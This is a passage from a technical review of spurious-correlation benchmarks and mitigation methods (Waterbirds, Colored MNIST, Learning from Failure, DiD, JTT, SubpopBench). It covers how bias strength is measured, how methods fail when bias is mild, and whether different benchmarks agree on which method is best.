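| Waterbirds | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 70.1% | 69.9% |

On Waterbirds, the comparison isn't quite fair to group DRO, because last-layer retraining fits the model's final layer on validation images, while group DRO uses them only for tuning. The validation set has 133 images of waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set.

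The details of the procedure also affect its score. The original version draws several balanced subsets and penalises large weights. Luo and colleagues tried a single run without either step, on their own ERM networks, and got 89.7% on Waterbirds but only 62.8% on CelebA. Using this reduced version as a baseline would make a paper's own method look much better on CelebA.

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced SubpopBench, which widened the comparison to 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, with more than 10,000 trained models. The algorithms helped with spurious correlations and class imbalance, but did little when an attribute was rare overall or absent from the training data. Choosing models by worst-class accuracy worked surprisingly well. Higher worst-group accuracy sometimes came with lower scores on other measures, such as the precision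 of the worst class (the share of predictions of that class that are correct), so a method can rank first on worst-group accuracy by producing more false alarms.

### Waterbirds scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still test new methods on Waterbirds. Li and colleagues' method, NSF, looks for images whose features lie closer to the average of the wrong class, then learns to shrink the features responsible. Garg and colleagues' neural classification trees (NCT) create separate branches for the images that a network gets wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) describes TCSL-CS, which selects 10% of the training images and trains an ordinary ERM network on them.

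| Method | Group labels | Worst-group accuracy | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | None | 72.6% | Li and colleagues |
| ERM | None | 73.2% ± 4.2 | Luo and colleagues |
| ERM, balanced classes | None | 81.2% ± 2.3 | Fazla and Hashemi |
| NCT | None | 88.0% ± 0.9 | Garg and colleagues |
| SAGE | None | 89.5% ± 0.1 | Luo and colleagues |
| ERM, balanced groups | Training and validation | 90.0% ± 0.8 | Fazla and Hashemi |
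| NSF | None | 91.1% ± 0.6 | Li and colleagues |
| TCSL-CS | None | 91.9% ± 0.4 | Fazla and Hashemi |
| ERM, 10% subset balanced by group | Training | 92.7% ± 0.6 | Fazla and Hashemi |

Four papers are a small sample, but their results suggest that Waterbirds is still useful for telling methods that address the correlation from plain ERM, and is of little use for ranking the good ones. The four new methods are within 3.9 points of each other, or about 25 test images if waterbirds on land are still the worst group. Chance in the choice of test birds probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the highest and lowest scores, but it could easily explain the gaps between adjacent ones. Scores also can't rise much further, because the suspected species errors would limit even a network that identified every bird's true class to about 93%.

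The methods' gains over their own papers' baselines are hard to compare because the baselines differ. TCSL-CS has the highest score of the four new methods but the smallest gain, 10.8 points, because Fazla and Hashemi's ERM baseline balances the classes and is much stronger. NCT gains the most, 24.7 points, despite having the lowest score, because Garg and colleagues quote an older ERM result of 63.3%.

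The result for TCSL-CS also depends on the subset happening to be about twice the number of bias-conflicting images. Ten per cent of the training set is about 480 images, and the set contains 240 bias-conflicting ones, so a rule that selected all of them would produce a subset in which the background was no longer correlated with the bird. Even a standard rule that picks the images with the largest early errors reached 88.1%, compared with 62.2% for a random 10%.

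This can't happen on a version of Colored MNIST in which 99.5% of the training images are bias-aligned, because a 10% subset would be at least 95% aligned even if it included every conflicting image. The same standard rule scored 52.7%, a subset balanced by group 71.7% and TCSL-CS 83.4%. This dataset separates the methods far more clearly, but its published baseline scores are inconsistent. Fazla and Hashemi give group DRO's score as 58.7%, while Garg and colleagues give 78.5%. Both papers quote identical results for several other methods, so both teams apparently regard the dataset as the same.

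### What pretrained weights contribute

Most Waterbirds experiments start from a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, many of which show birds. A method's score may therefore partly reflect how well it preserves what the network learned from ImageNet.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, examined this on datasets from DomainBed, including Office-Home, which contains pictures of everyday objects in four styles. They compared training only the last layer, which keeps the pretrained features, with training the whole network, which adapts those features to the training domains. They tested both on a domain left out of training.

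| Test data | Pretraining | Last layer only | Whole network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs in PACS | ImageNet images and labels | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| Sketches in PACS | ImageNet images and labels | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| Office-Home, average of four domains | ImageNet images and labels | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| Office-Home, average of four domains | ImageNet images only | 43.4% | 57.3% |

Training on the other domains helped a great deal when the test images were sketches, but not at all when they were photographs like those in ImageNet. Yu and colleagues conclude that pretraining with labels leaks information about the test data, and recommend pretraining on unlabeled images or not pretraining at all.

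The last row supports that conclusion less than it seems to, because features learned without labels may need more adaptation before a single layer can use them, whether or not the test data resemble ImageNet. The contrast between photographs and sketches is better evidence, because both cases use the same pretrained network.

Some methods use more outside knowledge than others. SAGE depends on two other pretrained models. It uses CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions, for its clusters, and Stable Diffusion for its extra images. Fazla and Hashemi showed how much such a component can matter when they tested D2, a data-selection method that needs a measure of similarity between images. On Waterbirds, D2 scored 89.9% with ResNet features and 90.4% with CLIP features. On MetaShift's cats and dogs, the same change raised worst-group accuracy from 26.9% to 78.0%. A table that records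 only the use of group labels would not distinguish these two versions.

### Familiar backgrounds and new ones

A test can break a spurious correlation by pairing familiar backgrounds with the wrong classes, which makes the images bias-conflicting, or by using backgrounds that never occurred in training, which are meant to be bias-neutral.

Hidayat (2026), in *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, a bachelor's thesis, ran both tests on the same networks. The images are black MNIST digits on small colour photographs. Each digit has its own set of photographs in training, so the background alone gives the answer. One test reshuffles the sets among the digits, and the other takes photographs from a reserved pool. Hidayat wanted to know whether an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, relies less on the background. With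 four photographs per digit, the accuracies were:

| Test backgrounds | One network | Ensemble of eight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar, reshuffled | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| New | 45.7% | 67.6% |

The ensemble looks like a major improvement on new backgrounds but hardly helps on reshuffled ones. A familiar background pushes most of the eight networks towards the same wrong digit, so averaging can't remove the error. A new background probably pushes them towards different digits, so their errors partly cancel.

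The reshuffled test can also be used to measure reliance on the cue directly, by counting how often the prediction is the digit paired with that background in training. With eight photographs per digit, this share was 26.9% for one network and 16.3% for the ensemble, while accuracy was 71.3% for one network and 88.4% for the ensemble. The gain depended on the loss function. Hidayat had trained these networks with a squared-error loss. With the more common cross-entropy loss, one network scored about 38% and the ensemble about 37%.

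New backgrounds make errors harder to interpret, because a network may fail on an unfamiliar scene for reasons unrelated to the old correlation. Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and Spawrious mostly test familiar kinds of cue in new combinations. In MetaShift, as Luo and colleagues use it, the training photographs show cats with sofas and beds and dogs with benches and bikes, but every test photograph shows an animal with a shelf. The two test groups are the 201 cats and the 259 dogs, so worst-group accuracy equals worst-class accuracy. SAGE's worst-group accuracy of 79.1%, against 64.2% for ERM, could mean that it relies less on background objects, or that its generated images made it better at recognising cats and dogs.

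## Comparing injected bias with the bias in real datasets

In most of the benchmarks described so far, the spurious attribute matches the target in at least 95% of the training examples, which is far more lopsided than the pneumonia data. In *Towards Real World Debiasing* (also circulated as *Rethinking Debiasing*), Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2024) measured how injected and real bias differ, then tested whether mitigation methods still work when the bias is milder.

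### Three older measures of a spurious correlation

Earlier papers measured the strength of a correlation in three ways. Write y for the target and s for the spurious attribute, and suppose that the value a of the spurious attribute goes with class b:

- P(s = a given y = b), the share of the class that has the cue
- P(y = b given s = a), the share of examples with the cue that belong to the class
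- H(y given s), the conditional entropy, or the average uncertainty about the target that remains for someone who knows the spurious attribute

The share of a class that has the spurious attribute can differ greatly from the share of examples with that attribute that belong to the class. For example, Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the chest X-rays that show pneumonia, but only 34% of its X-rays show pneumonia. Wang and colleagues argue for the second measure, which conditions on the spurious attribute, because a model that has learned an easy cue uses it to predict the target, not the other way round.

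Both probabilities also depend on how common the class or the cue is overall. Of the NIH films, 98.8% show no pneumonia, but so do 89.7% of all the films, so the link is weaker than the first figure suggests. Similarly, if 95% of films carry an "R" marker, about 95% of the pneumonia films will carry one even if the marker is unrelated to the disease.

Nam and colleagues use the third measure, conditional entropy, and call a dataset biased when it is close to zero. If the target classes are very unevenly distributed, conditional entropy is low even when the target and the attribute are unrelated, because there is little uncertainty about the target to begin with. Conditional entropy is also a single number for the whole attribute, so it can't show that one value is a strong cue and another a weak one.

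Wang and colleagues add that two distributions can be equally uncertain and still very different. Suppose 80% of all images show cats and 20% show dogs, while among images with a sofa the shares are reversed. The entropy is the same in both cases, although a sofa is a strong cue for a dog. This objection applies only to a single value of the attribute. Averaged over all values, entropy falls below its overall level whenever the attribute and the class are linked. The size of that fall, called the mutual information, is a sound measure for a dataset as a whole.

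### Bias magnitude and bias prevalence

Wang and colleagues instead compare the overall distribution of the target with its distribution among examples that share one value of the spurious attribute. They use the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

magnitude of a = sum over classes of P(y) × ln[P(y) / P(y given s = a)]

The magnitude is zero if the value a carries no information about the target. Bias prevalence then adds up how common the strongly biased values are:

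prevalence = sum of P(s = a) over all values a whose magnitude exceeds a threshold

Examples whose value falls below the threshold are bias-neutral.

For Waterbirds, the share of each bird type, overall and on each background, can be calculated from the training counts. Landbirds make up 76.8% of the images and waterbirds 23.2%. On land backgrounds, those shares are 98.4% and 1.6%, and on water backgrounds they are 14.8% and 85.2%.

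magnitude of land = 0.768 × ln(0.768 / 0.984) + 0.232 × ln(0.232 / 0.016) = 0.43

magnitude of water = 0.768 × ln(0.768 / 0.148) + 0.232 × ln(0.232 / 0.852) = 0.96

At a threshold of 0.1, both backgrounds count as biased and the prevalence is 1. At a threshold of 0.5, only water counts, and the prevalence is 0.26. Above 0.96 it is zero. The same calculation works for other datasets whose counts or probabilities are known:

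| Dataset | Value of the spurious attribute | Share of examples | Magnitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | Water | 26% | 0.96 |
| Waterbirds | Land | 74% | 0.43 |
| Two-colour Colored MNIST, training environments pooled | Red or green | About half each | 0.34 each |
| Pneumonia X-rays | Mount Sinai | 27% | 0.16 |
| Pneumonia X-rays | NIH | 73% | 0.13 |

Under this formula, the magnitude is infinite if a class never occurs with some value of the cue, as in BAR's original training set, where every place belongs to one action. The magnitude also depends on the number of classes. A cue that is right 95% of the time has a magnitude of 0.83 with two equally common classes and 2.38 with ten. Comparing ten-class Colored MNIST with a two-class natural dataset therefore exaggerates the difference between them.

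### COCO and COMPAS against the benchmarks

Wang and colleagues study real bias mainly in two datasets. COCO is a large collection of photographs from the web, in which skateboards appear mostly with men. COMPAS records the race of convicted criminals and the risk levels a commercial algorithm gave them. At a threshold of 0.1, the prevalence of bias was 0.08 in COCO and 0.15 in COMPAS, compared with 1 in the benchmarks. The magnitudes were also much lower, and Wang and colleagues remark on how low they are in COMPAS even though models still pick up the bias.

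Two datasets are a small sample, and COMPAS is an unusual choice. Its target is the risk level the algorithm assigned, not whether the person reoffended, so the target's correlation with race mostly reflects a problem with the labels. An appendix plots two more tables of personal data, one linking race to income and the other linking age to creditworthiness, and neither resembles the artificially biased benchmarks.

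The same appendix contains a counterexample from CelebA, a dataset of unedited photographs in which most of the people with heavy make-up are women. Wang and colleagues write that the plot of make-up against gender has the same diagonal pattern as the benchmarks, with nearly every example in a matching pair.

The pneumonia data is another partial exception. Both hospitals have magnitudes just above 0.1, so its prevalence at that threshold is 1, as in Waterbirds. At a threshold of 0.2, its prevalence would be zero. The low magnitudes fit the claim that real bias is low in magnitude, but the prevalence of 1 doesn't fit the claim that it affects few examples. Researchers pooled the films from two hospitals, but many medical datasets are built that way, and the correlation was strong enough to inflate the model's AUC.

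Prevalence is also measured one attribute at a time, and only for attributes that somebody has annotated. COCO has labels for skateboards but not for camera models or photographers. If a dataset had twenty independent cues and each affected a random 5% of the images, about 64% of the images would carry at least one. Most examples could therefore be biased in some way even if the prevalence for any one attribute is low.

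### When can both values be strong cues?

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect low prevalence. It applies to a target and a spurious attribute with two values each. Imagine a set of photographs in which each shows one person. Half show men, 2% show a skateboard, and 90% of the skateboard photographs show men:

| | Man | Woman |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Skateboard** | 1.8% | 0.2% |
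| **No skateboard** | 48.2% | 49.8% |

Suppose gender is the target. The presence of a skateboard raises the probability that the person is a man from 50% to 90%, a magnitude of 0.51. The absence of a skateboard raises the probability that the person is a woman from 50% to only 50.8%, a magnitude of about 0.0001. The prevalence is therefore 2%, the share of photographs with a skateboard, and the other 98% are bias-neutral.

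This imbalance is unavoidable, because the probabilities with and without the cue have to average out to the overall one:

share with the cue × shift with the cue = share without the cue × shift without the cue

Here, 2% of the photographs shift by 40 percentage points, so the other 98% can only shift by about 0.8.

The first proposition follows from this. If the presence and absence of a skateboard are both near-perfect cues, nearly every photograph with a skateboard shows a man and nearly every photograph without one shows a woman. Photographs with skateboards must therefore be about as common as photographs of men. Wang and colleagues make this precise by dividing each shift by the largest possible shift and requiring both results to exceed a threshold between 0 and 1. As the threshold approaches 1, the share of examples with the cue must approach the share in the matching class.

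The condition is strict only for severe bias. If half the people are men and the threshold is 0.9, skateboards must appear in 47% to 53% of the photographs. With a threshold of 0.1, any share from 9% to 91% is allowed. The pneumonia data passes a threshold of 0.26, although Mount Sinai supplied 27% of the films and only 10% of all films show pneumonia.

The second proposition concerns a cue and a class that are equally common but both rare. The next table shows what happens to the KL magnitudes when the cue produces 90% of the largest possible shift:

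| Share of examples with the cue, and in the matching class | Magnitude when the cue is present | Magnitude when the cue is absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 1.85 | 0.14 |
| 1% | 2.23 | 0.01 |

As the cue gets rarer, its presence becomes more informative and its absence provides almost no information. This pattern is mild in Waterbirds, where water backgrounds and waterbirds each make up about a quarter of the training set, and the magnitude is about twice as high for water as for land.

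The propositions give the conditions a dataset needs for high prevalence, but how often natural datasets meet them has to be measured. CelebA's make-up labels come close enough. The two results also use different definitions. Both values in every row of the table are equally biased under the rescaled shift in the first proposition, and the last row looks like a low-prevalence dataset only under the KL magnitude.

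Another weakness is that, for a rare target such as a disease, a low magnitude doesn't mean that a model has little to gain from the cue. The skateboard example shows this if the roles are reversed, so that the skateboard is the target and gender is the cue. Skateboards appear in 3.6% of the photographs of men and 0.4% of those of women. Both magnitudes are below 0.02, so the prevalence is zero at any sensible threshold. But a man is nine times as likely as a woman to have a skateboard, and ranking the photographs by gender alone would give an AUC of 0.70.

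### Milder versions of the benchmarks

Wang and colleagues next built versions of Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10 with different amounts of bias. In the Colored MNIST versions, the background is coloured.

| Version | Colours that go with a digit | How often such a colour is right | Magnitude of such a colour (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | 10 | 98% | 3.20 |
| One strong colour | 1 | 98% | 3.20 |
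| Ten weak colours | 10 | 50% | 0.37 |
| No bias | 0 | 10% | 0 |

They describe the version with ten weak colours as low in both magnitude and prevalence. But by their own threshold of 0.1, all ten colours are biased and the prevalence is 1. A colour that predicts the digit correctly half the time is a strong cue when there are ten digits. It has the same magnitude as a cue that predicts the class correctly 86% of the time when there are two equally common classes.

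The version with one strong colour has a similar problem. If all colours and digits are equally common, nearly every image of the chosen digit has the strong colour. Any other colour then almost rules that digit out, which gives it a magnitude of 0.29. Both versions are much less biased than the usual benchmarks, but they aren't copies of COCO or COMPAS.

The table below compares the accuracy of Learning from Failure and ERM on bias-conflicting test images, or on all test images when there is no bias.

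| Version | Colored MNIST, ERM | Colored MNIST, Learning from Failure | Corrupted CIFAR-10, ERM | Corrupted CIFAR-10, Learning from Failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | 48.5% | 65.6% | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| One strong cue | 85.2% | 58.0% | 55.9% | 47.7% |
| Ten weak cues | 91.1% | 68.4% | 62.5% | 55.0% |
| No bias | 94.14% | 70.19% | 67.91% | 52.04% |

Learning from Failure outperforms ERM only when the bias is severe. On Colored MNIST, its accuracy stays between 58% and 70% however biased the training data is, while ERM's nearly doubles as the bias weakens. Even when the training data has no bias, Learning from Failure misclassifies three in ten digits.

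Milder bias still lowers accuracy under ERM. One strong colour lowers accuracy to 85.2% on the images where it is misleading, nine points below the network trained without bias. Average accuracy on the balanced test set is higher, at 89.8%, because few test images have that colour on the wrong digit. This leaves room for a mitigation method to improve accuracy on the misleading images, but Learning from Failure lowers it there as well.

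### Do other researchers find the same reversal?

In *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, Jung, Song and colleagues (2024) ran a more gradual test on Corrupted CIFAR-10, varying the share of bias-conflicting images from 0.5% to 90%, the level at which objects and corruptions are unrelated.

| Share of bias-conflicting images | ERM | Learning from Failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 20.5% | 25.3% |
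| 5% | 40.2% | 46.2% |
| 20% | 59.5% | 59.8% |
| 30% | 65.6% | 60.6% |
| 50% | 71.3% | 60.4% |
| 90% (no bias) | 76.0% | 63.4% |

The advantage disappears at about 20% and becomes a loss by 30%. This strongly supports Wang and colleagues, because a different team found the same reversal and located it fairly precisely.

The size of the loss is much less certain. In *Hybrid Sample Synthesis-based Debiasing of Classifier in Limited Data Setting* (2023), Learning from Failure scored 71.8% and ERM 74.6% on the noise-and-blur variant of Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 50% bias-conflicting images. That is a difference of about three points, whereas Jung and colleagues reported eleven.

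Results for DisEnt, a method that swaps supposedly spurious features between images to create unusual combinations, also differ between studies. In that 2023 paper, DisEnt matched ERM at the 50% level. Jung and colleagues found it five points behind ERM at the same level, and Wang and colleagues found it nine points behind on unbiased data.

The crossover also doesn't stay at 20% on other data. On Colored MNIST, Jung and colleagues' ERM network already beat Learning from Failure when only 2% of the images were bias-conflicting (93.9% against 85.7%). Nam and colleagues found Learning from Failure well ahead at that level, mostly because their ERM network was much weaker.

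On two datasets of photographs, even the winner changes with the team:

| Dataset | Team | ERM | Learning from Failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds, worst group | Wang and colleagues | 56.5% | 50.0% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | Jung and colleagues | 68.7% | 75.3% |
| NICO, average | Wang and colleagues | 42.6% | 51.7% |
| NICO, average | Jung and colleagues | 39.6% | 34.6% |

NICO consists of animal photographs, which both teams selected so that each animal appears more often in some settings than others. *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (2024) also notes that published results for Learning from Failure vary between studies, and warns that the settings it used for two rival methods may not be the best.

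Settings could matter a lot here, because Wang and colleagues kept the defaults from the original papers, and the methods' inventors had worked with severely biased data. A practitioner with unbiased data would also notice the damage, since accuracy on an ordinary validation set would be 70% for Learning from Failure and 94% for ERM. When the bias is unknown, it is harder to decide whether to use the method, because a drop in validation accuracy could mean that the method has done damage or that it has removed a cue that was inflating the score.

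Some mitigation methods don't reduce accuracy when there is no bias. On the original CIFAR-10, *Model Debiasing by Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) reports 92.94% accuracy for ERM and 93.65% and 94.02% for two methods that mix training images. Mixing images may improve generalisation whether or not the data is biased, so these results don't show that the methods can detect unbiased data.

### Why the helper network fails

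Learning from Failure gives little weight to images that its helper network classifies easily. Under severe bias, these are the bias-aligned images. When only one colour is a strong cue, most images have a colour that doesn't predict any digit, so the helper can classify them only by shape. It learns to do so because there are so many of them. The method then gives these images little weight when training the main network, even though they are the most useful for learning about digits.

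The weight also falls as the main network's loss rises, which makes the problem worse. If the helper's loss on a neutral image is 0.02, for example, the weight drops from about 0.04 to 0.01 when the main network's loss goes from 0.5 to 2. The method therefore gives the least weight to images on which the helper's loss is low and the main network's loss is high.

Wang and colleagues tracked the weights during training on the version with one strong colour and found that neutral images got low weights. They attribute this to a reliance on high prevalence. In another experiment, the accuracy of Learning from Failure generally rose as they increased the number of strongly biased colours.

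This explanation doesn't fully cover the version with ten weak colours, where Learning from Failure scored 23 points below ERM. For that version, Wang and colleagues set the threshold to zero, which makes every image either bias-aligned or bias-conflicting and leaves no neutral images to neglect. The likely reason is similar to theirs. Colour predicts the right digit only half the time, so the helper has to learn the digits to reduce its loss further, and the bias-conflicting images then become easy too.

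*Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) had already found that the helper needs heavily biased training data. In experiments that changed only the helper's training set, removing most of the bias-conflicting images improved Learning from Failure, while removing bias-aligned ones made it worse. The paper's remedy, BiasEnsemble, uses several briefly trained networks to filter out likely bias-conflicting images before the helper trains.

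In Wang and colleagues' tests, BiasEnsemble raised the accuracy of Learning from Failure from 70% to 84% on unbiased Colored MNIST, still ten points below ERM. On unbiased Corrupted CIFAR-10, it added less than four points, leaving Learning from Failure twelve points below ERM.

Newer methods still depend on an easily identified cue. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) presents a method that removes parts of a trained network, and tests it on a coloured version of MNIST with 99% to 99.7% bias-aligned images. When the true colours are unavailable, the method uses the predictions of a network trained for one pass over the data, which closely match the colours. At 99.7%, accuracy rose from 66.1% to 90.4%. However, a network trained on less biased data might not identify the colours nearly as well.

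### Debias in Destruction

To fix this, Wang and colleagues propose Debias in Destruction (DiD), which obscures the target in the images given to the helper. A program cuts each of these images into square patches and shuffles them. This breaks up the shape of a digit but leaves its background colour, so the helper has little to learn except the colour. The main network still trains on intact images.

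The transformation depends on the task. For text, the program shuffles the words, which keeps words such as "never" but scrambles the sentence's meaning. For hair colour in CelebA, it converts the photographs to grayscale.

Over both datasets and both milder kinds of bias, DiD improved Learning from Failure by an average of 16.6 points and DisEnt by 11.7. A comparison with ERM is less flattering. The next table gives the accuracy of Learning from Failure with DiD, measured as before, with its distance from ERM in brackets:

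| Version | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | 66.9% (+18.4) | 37.1% (+7.7) |
| One strong cue | 90.5% (+5.3) | 54.8% (−1.0) |
| Ten weak cues | 91.0% (−0.1) | 62.0% (−0.5) |
| No bias | 93.2% (−1.0) | 57.3% (−10.6) |

Under milder bias, DiD mostly cancels the damage done by the original method. Wang and colleagues added it to four methods and tested them on these two datasets. All four then beat ERM on the bias-conflicting images of Colored MNIST with one strong colour, though with somewhat lower average accuracy. None beat ERM in the other three milder cases. Someone who knew the bias was mild would usually have done as well or better with ordinary training.

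The gains on Corrupted CIFAR-10 also depend heavily on patch size. With one strong corruption, shuffling patches of eight pixels raised the average accuracy of Learning from Failure from 54.2% to 63.1%. Eight other ways of destroying the image, including patches of 2, 4 and 16 pixels, changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +1.6 points.

DiD needs no group labels, but it needs a transformation that destroys the target and preserves the cue. Such a transformation is easy to find when the target is a shape and the cue is a colour. In the pneumonia films, the traces of the hospital would probably survive shuffling, since most regions of a film were enough to identify the hospital. A cloudy patch of lung might survive as well, and the helper would then also learn about the disease. Wang and colleagues call the performance of the repaired methods far from satisfactory.

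Jung and colleagues correct a network that has already been trained. They use a technique for finding wrong labels, which estimates how much the network's prediction for each training image would change if that image were removed from the training set. They apply it early in training, when the network relies mostly on the cue, and select the images with the largest change. They then fine-tune the fully trained network on those images and a sample of the rest.

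Applying this to an ERM network on Corrupted CIFAR-10 raised accuracy from 40.2% to 49.3% with 5% bias-conflicting images and from 59.5% to 62.8% with 20%. Without bias, it lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Applied to a DisEnt network, it beat ERM with 50% bias-conflicting images (72.8% against 71.3%), so mitigation methods can help even when bias is mild. Without bias, however, that combination was almost six points less accurate than ERM.

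### Just Train Twice on natural data

All the milder versions above are synthetic, so they show what happens when the numbers change but not what happens with natural cues. For those, Wang and colleagues tested JTT, which retrains a network with more weight on the examples it first got wrong. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | ERM | JTT | JTT with DiD | Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
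| MultiNLI | 76.4% | 73.0% | 75.7% | 78.7% |
| CivilComments | 50.9% | 59.5% | 65.9% | 80.2% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 45.6% | 73.1% | 81.6% | 91.5% |

Wang and colleagues' results are more favourable to existing methods than their conclusion that these methods can't handle real-world bias. On its own, JTT beat ERM by 9 points on CivilComments and by 28 on CelebA. However, average accuracy on CelebA fell from 95.8% to 80.5%, and adding DiD recovered only about six of the lost points.

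MultiNLI is the only dataset on which JTT did worse than ERM, and adding DiD still left it slightly below. ERM's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI was only four points below its average, compared with 41 points on CivilComments and 50 on CelebA, so a mitigation method had little to correct. The results on the three datasets suggest that the size of this gap is a better guide to JTT's benefit than whether the data is natural. Measuring the gap requires group labels, at least for a test set.

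The exact gains are doubtful because of the baselines. ERM's 76.4% on MultiNLI is ten points higher than the score Sagawa and colleagues reported, and a weaker baseline might have made JTT look useful. On CelebA, *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) quotes 81.1% for JTT with group labels for validation, about the same as Wang and colleagues got with DiD. Better tuning may therefore achieve some of the improvement from 73.1%.

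Group DRO had the highest score on all three datasets. Wang and colleagues included it only as an upper limit, because it uses group labels, and they didn't report its scores on the milder synthetic versions. Their explanation for the failures doesn't apply to it, since it has no helper network that could mistake neutral examples for biased ones.

Mitigation methods can do worse than no mitigation when bias is strong, as well as when it is mild. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, found that several recent methods performed worse than an uncorrected classifier on UrbanCars, where both injected cues are strong.

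## Checking whether benchmarks agree on the best method

If a method's success on an injected bias predicts its success elsewhere, roughly the same methods should at least do best on different benchmarks. Bell and colleagues checked this with results from SubpopBench, the test suite of Yang and colleagues. The best method often differed between benchmarks, so Bell and colleagues proposed three requirements for a valid benchmark and a way to choose a method for a new dataset.

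### Waterbirds against NICO++

NICO++ contains photographs of 60 kinds of object, plant and animal in six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light. In the published results, last-layer retraining has the highest worst-group accuracy of 19 methods on Waterbirds and the second lowest on NICO++.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last-layer retraining | 91.0% | 90.4% | 23.7% |
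| LISA (trains on blends of examples) | 88.7% | 86.5% | 42.7% |
| Reweighting | 86.9% | 89.7% | 41.9% |
| MMD (makes features more alike across subsets of the data) | 83.9% | 24.4% | 40.7% |
| CRT (refits the classifier on balanced data) | 79.7% | 87.2% | 43.3% |
| Group DRO | 78.6% | 89.0% | 37.8% |
| ERM | 69.1% | 62.6% | 37.6% |

Bell and colleagues report that scores on Waterbirds and NICO++ are negatively correlated. They rule out saturation of one benchmark as the cause, because the standard deviation across methods is similar on both (6.2 and 5.8 points).

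The negative correlation is weak, at −0.15 across the 19 methods. With so few methods, it would have to be beyond about ±0.46 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. Excluding last-layer retraining changes it to +0.18. Correlating the ranks instead of the scores gives +0.16. The results are good evidence that Waterbirds doesn't predict the ranking of methods on NICO++, but not that it predicts the reverse ranking.

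The similar spreads are misleading too. Three methods with very low scores account for most of the spread on NICO++. The scores of the other 16 have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. A test group usually has 50 photographs, so a single photograph changes the group's score by two points. NICO++ also has hundreds of groups, so its worst-group score is the lowest of hundreds of noisy scores.

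The two datasets also test different things. Yang and colleagues classify NICO++ as involving imbalance and combinations missing from the training data, not spurious correlation. Last-layer retraining may do badly there because it has to fit a classifier for 60 classes on a small validation set. Its average accuracy on NICO++ was also low (75.6%, against 84.5% for ERM).

Waterbirds and CelebA make a fairer comparison, since both have a strong spurious correlation. Bell and colleagues call the agreement between the two benchmarks mild, and the correlation between methods' published scores on them is 0.38. Leaving out MMD raises it to 0.70, so the scores agree fairly well for the other methods. But someone who chose MMD for its good score on Waterbirds would end up 38 points below ERM on CelebA.

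Bell and colleagues found similar disagreement in WILDS, another collection of benchmarks. Yang and colleagues note that the WILDS study evaluated only four methods, too few for a meaningful correlation.

### The same benchmark, run twice

Bell and colleagues also ran the SubpopBench methods themselves. They chose each method's settings on validation data, whereas the published scores above come from settings chosen by worst-group accuracy on the test set. Across seven of the benchmarks that appear in both sets of results, the best method was the same only for CelebA and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds it changed from last-layer retraining to LISA, and on NICO++ it changed from CRT to focal loss. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well, had tied for fifteenth place on NICO++ in the published results.

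Some of these changes probably come from the different selection rules. But if the winner on one benchmark changes between two runs of the same software, there is little reason to expect two different benchmarks to have the same winner. Some of the apparent disagreement between benchmarks may be noise within each of them.

### Three requirements for a valid benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose that a benchmark for spurious correlations should meet three requirements:

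1. *ERM failure*: ordinary training should do worse on some groups than on others. They measure the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across groups.
2. *Discriminative power*: different methods should get different scores. They measure the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
3. *Convergent validity*: a benchmark should agree with similar benchmarks and disagree with dissimilar ones.

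Benchmarks on which ERM failed more also had more discriminative power, which makes sense because a mitigation method has little to improve if ERM already performs well on every group.

Convergent validity comes from the social sciences, where researchers compare a new test with an established test of the same thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that few if any AI benchmarks have been validated, so the benchmark used for comparison may be invalid. Bell and colleagues compare each benchmark with the others that meet the first two requirements. To decide which of those are similar, they need a measure of what a benchmark tests.

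### Deriving K

Three factors should determine how much harm a spurious correlation does: how often the target and the spurious attribute occur together, how easily the network can learn the attribute, and how easily it can learn the target. Bell and colleagues combine them in one number, K, by training the same network in two ways and comparing the results on the worst test group:

K = log [likelihood of the worst group's labels under the reweighted network / likelihood under the ERM network]

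The likelihood is the probability that a network gives to the correct labels. The reweighted network counts each training example in inverse proportion to the size of its group:

weight = number of training examples / number in the same group

In Waterbirds, each waterbird on land has a weight of 85.6 and each landbird on land a weight of 1.4. These weights make all four groups count equally, so using the background no longer reduces the training loss much.

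The published values of K are small enough that they must be averages per example. K is then simply ERM's average loss on the worst group minus the reweighted network's average loss on it. Suppose that ERM gives the correct label a probability of 0.2 and the reweighted network gives it 0.8:

K = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39

Waterbirds has a K of 1.32, so the reweighted network typically gives the correct label about 3.7 times the probability that ERM does. For CelebA, with a K of 2.39, the ratio is about 11. A negative K means that reweighting hurt predictions for the worst group.

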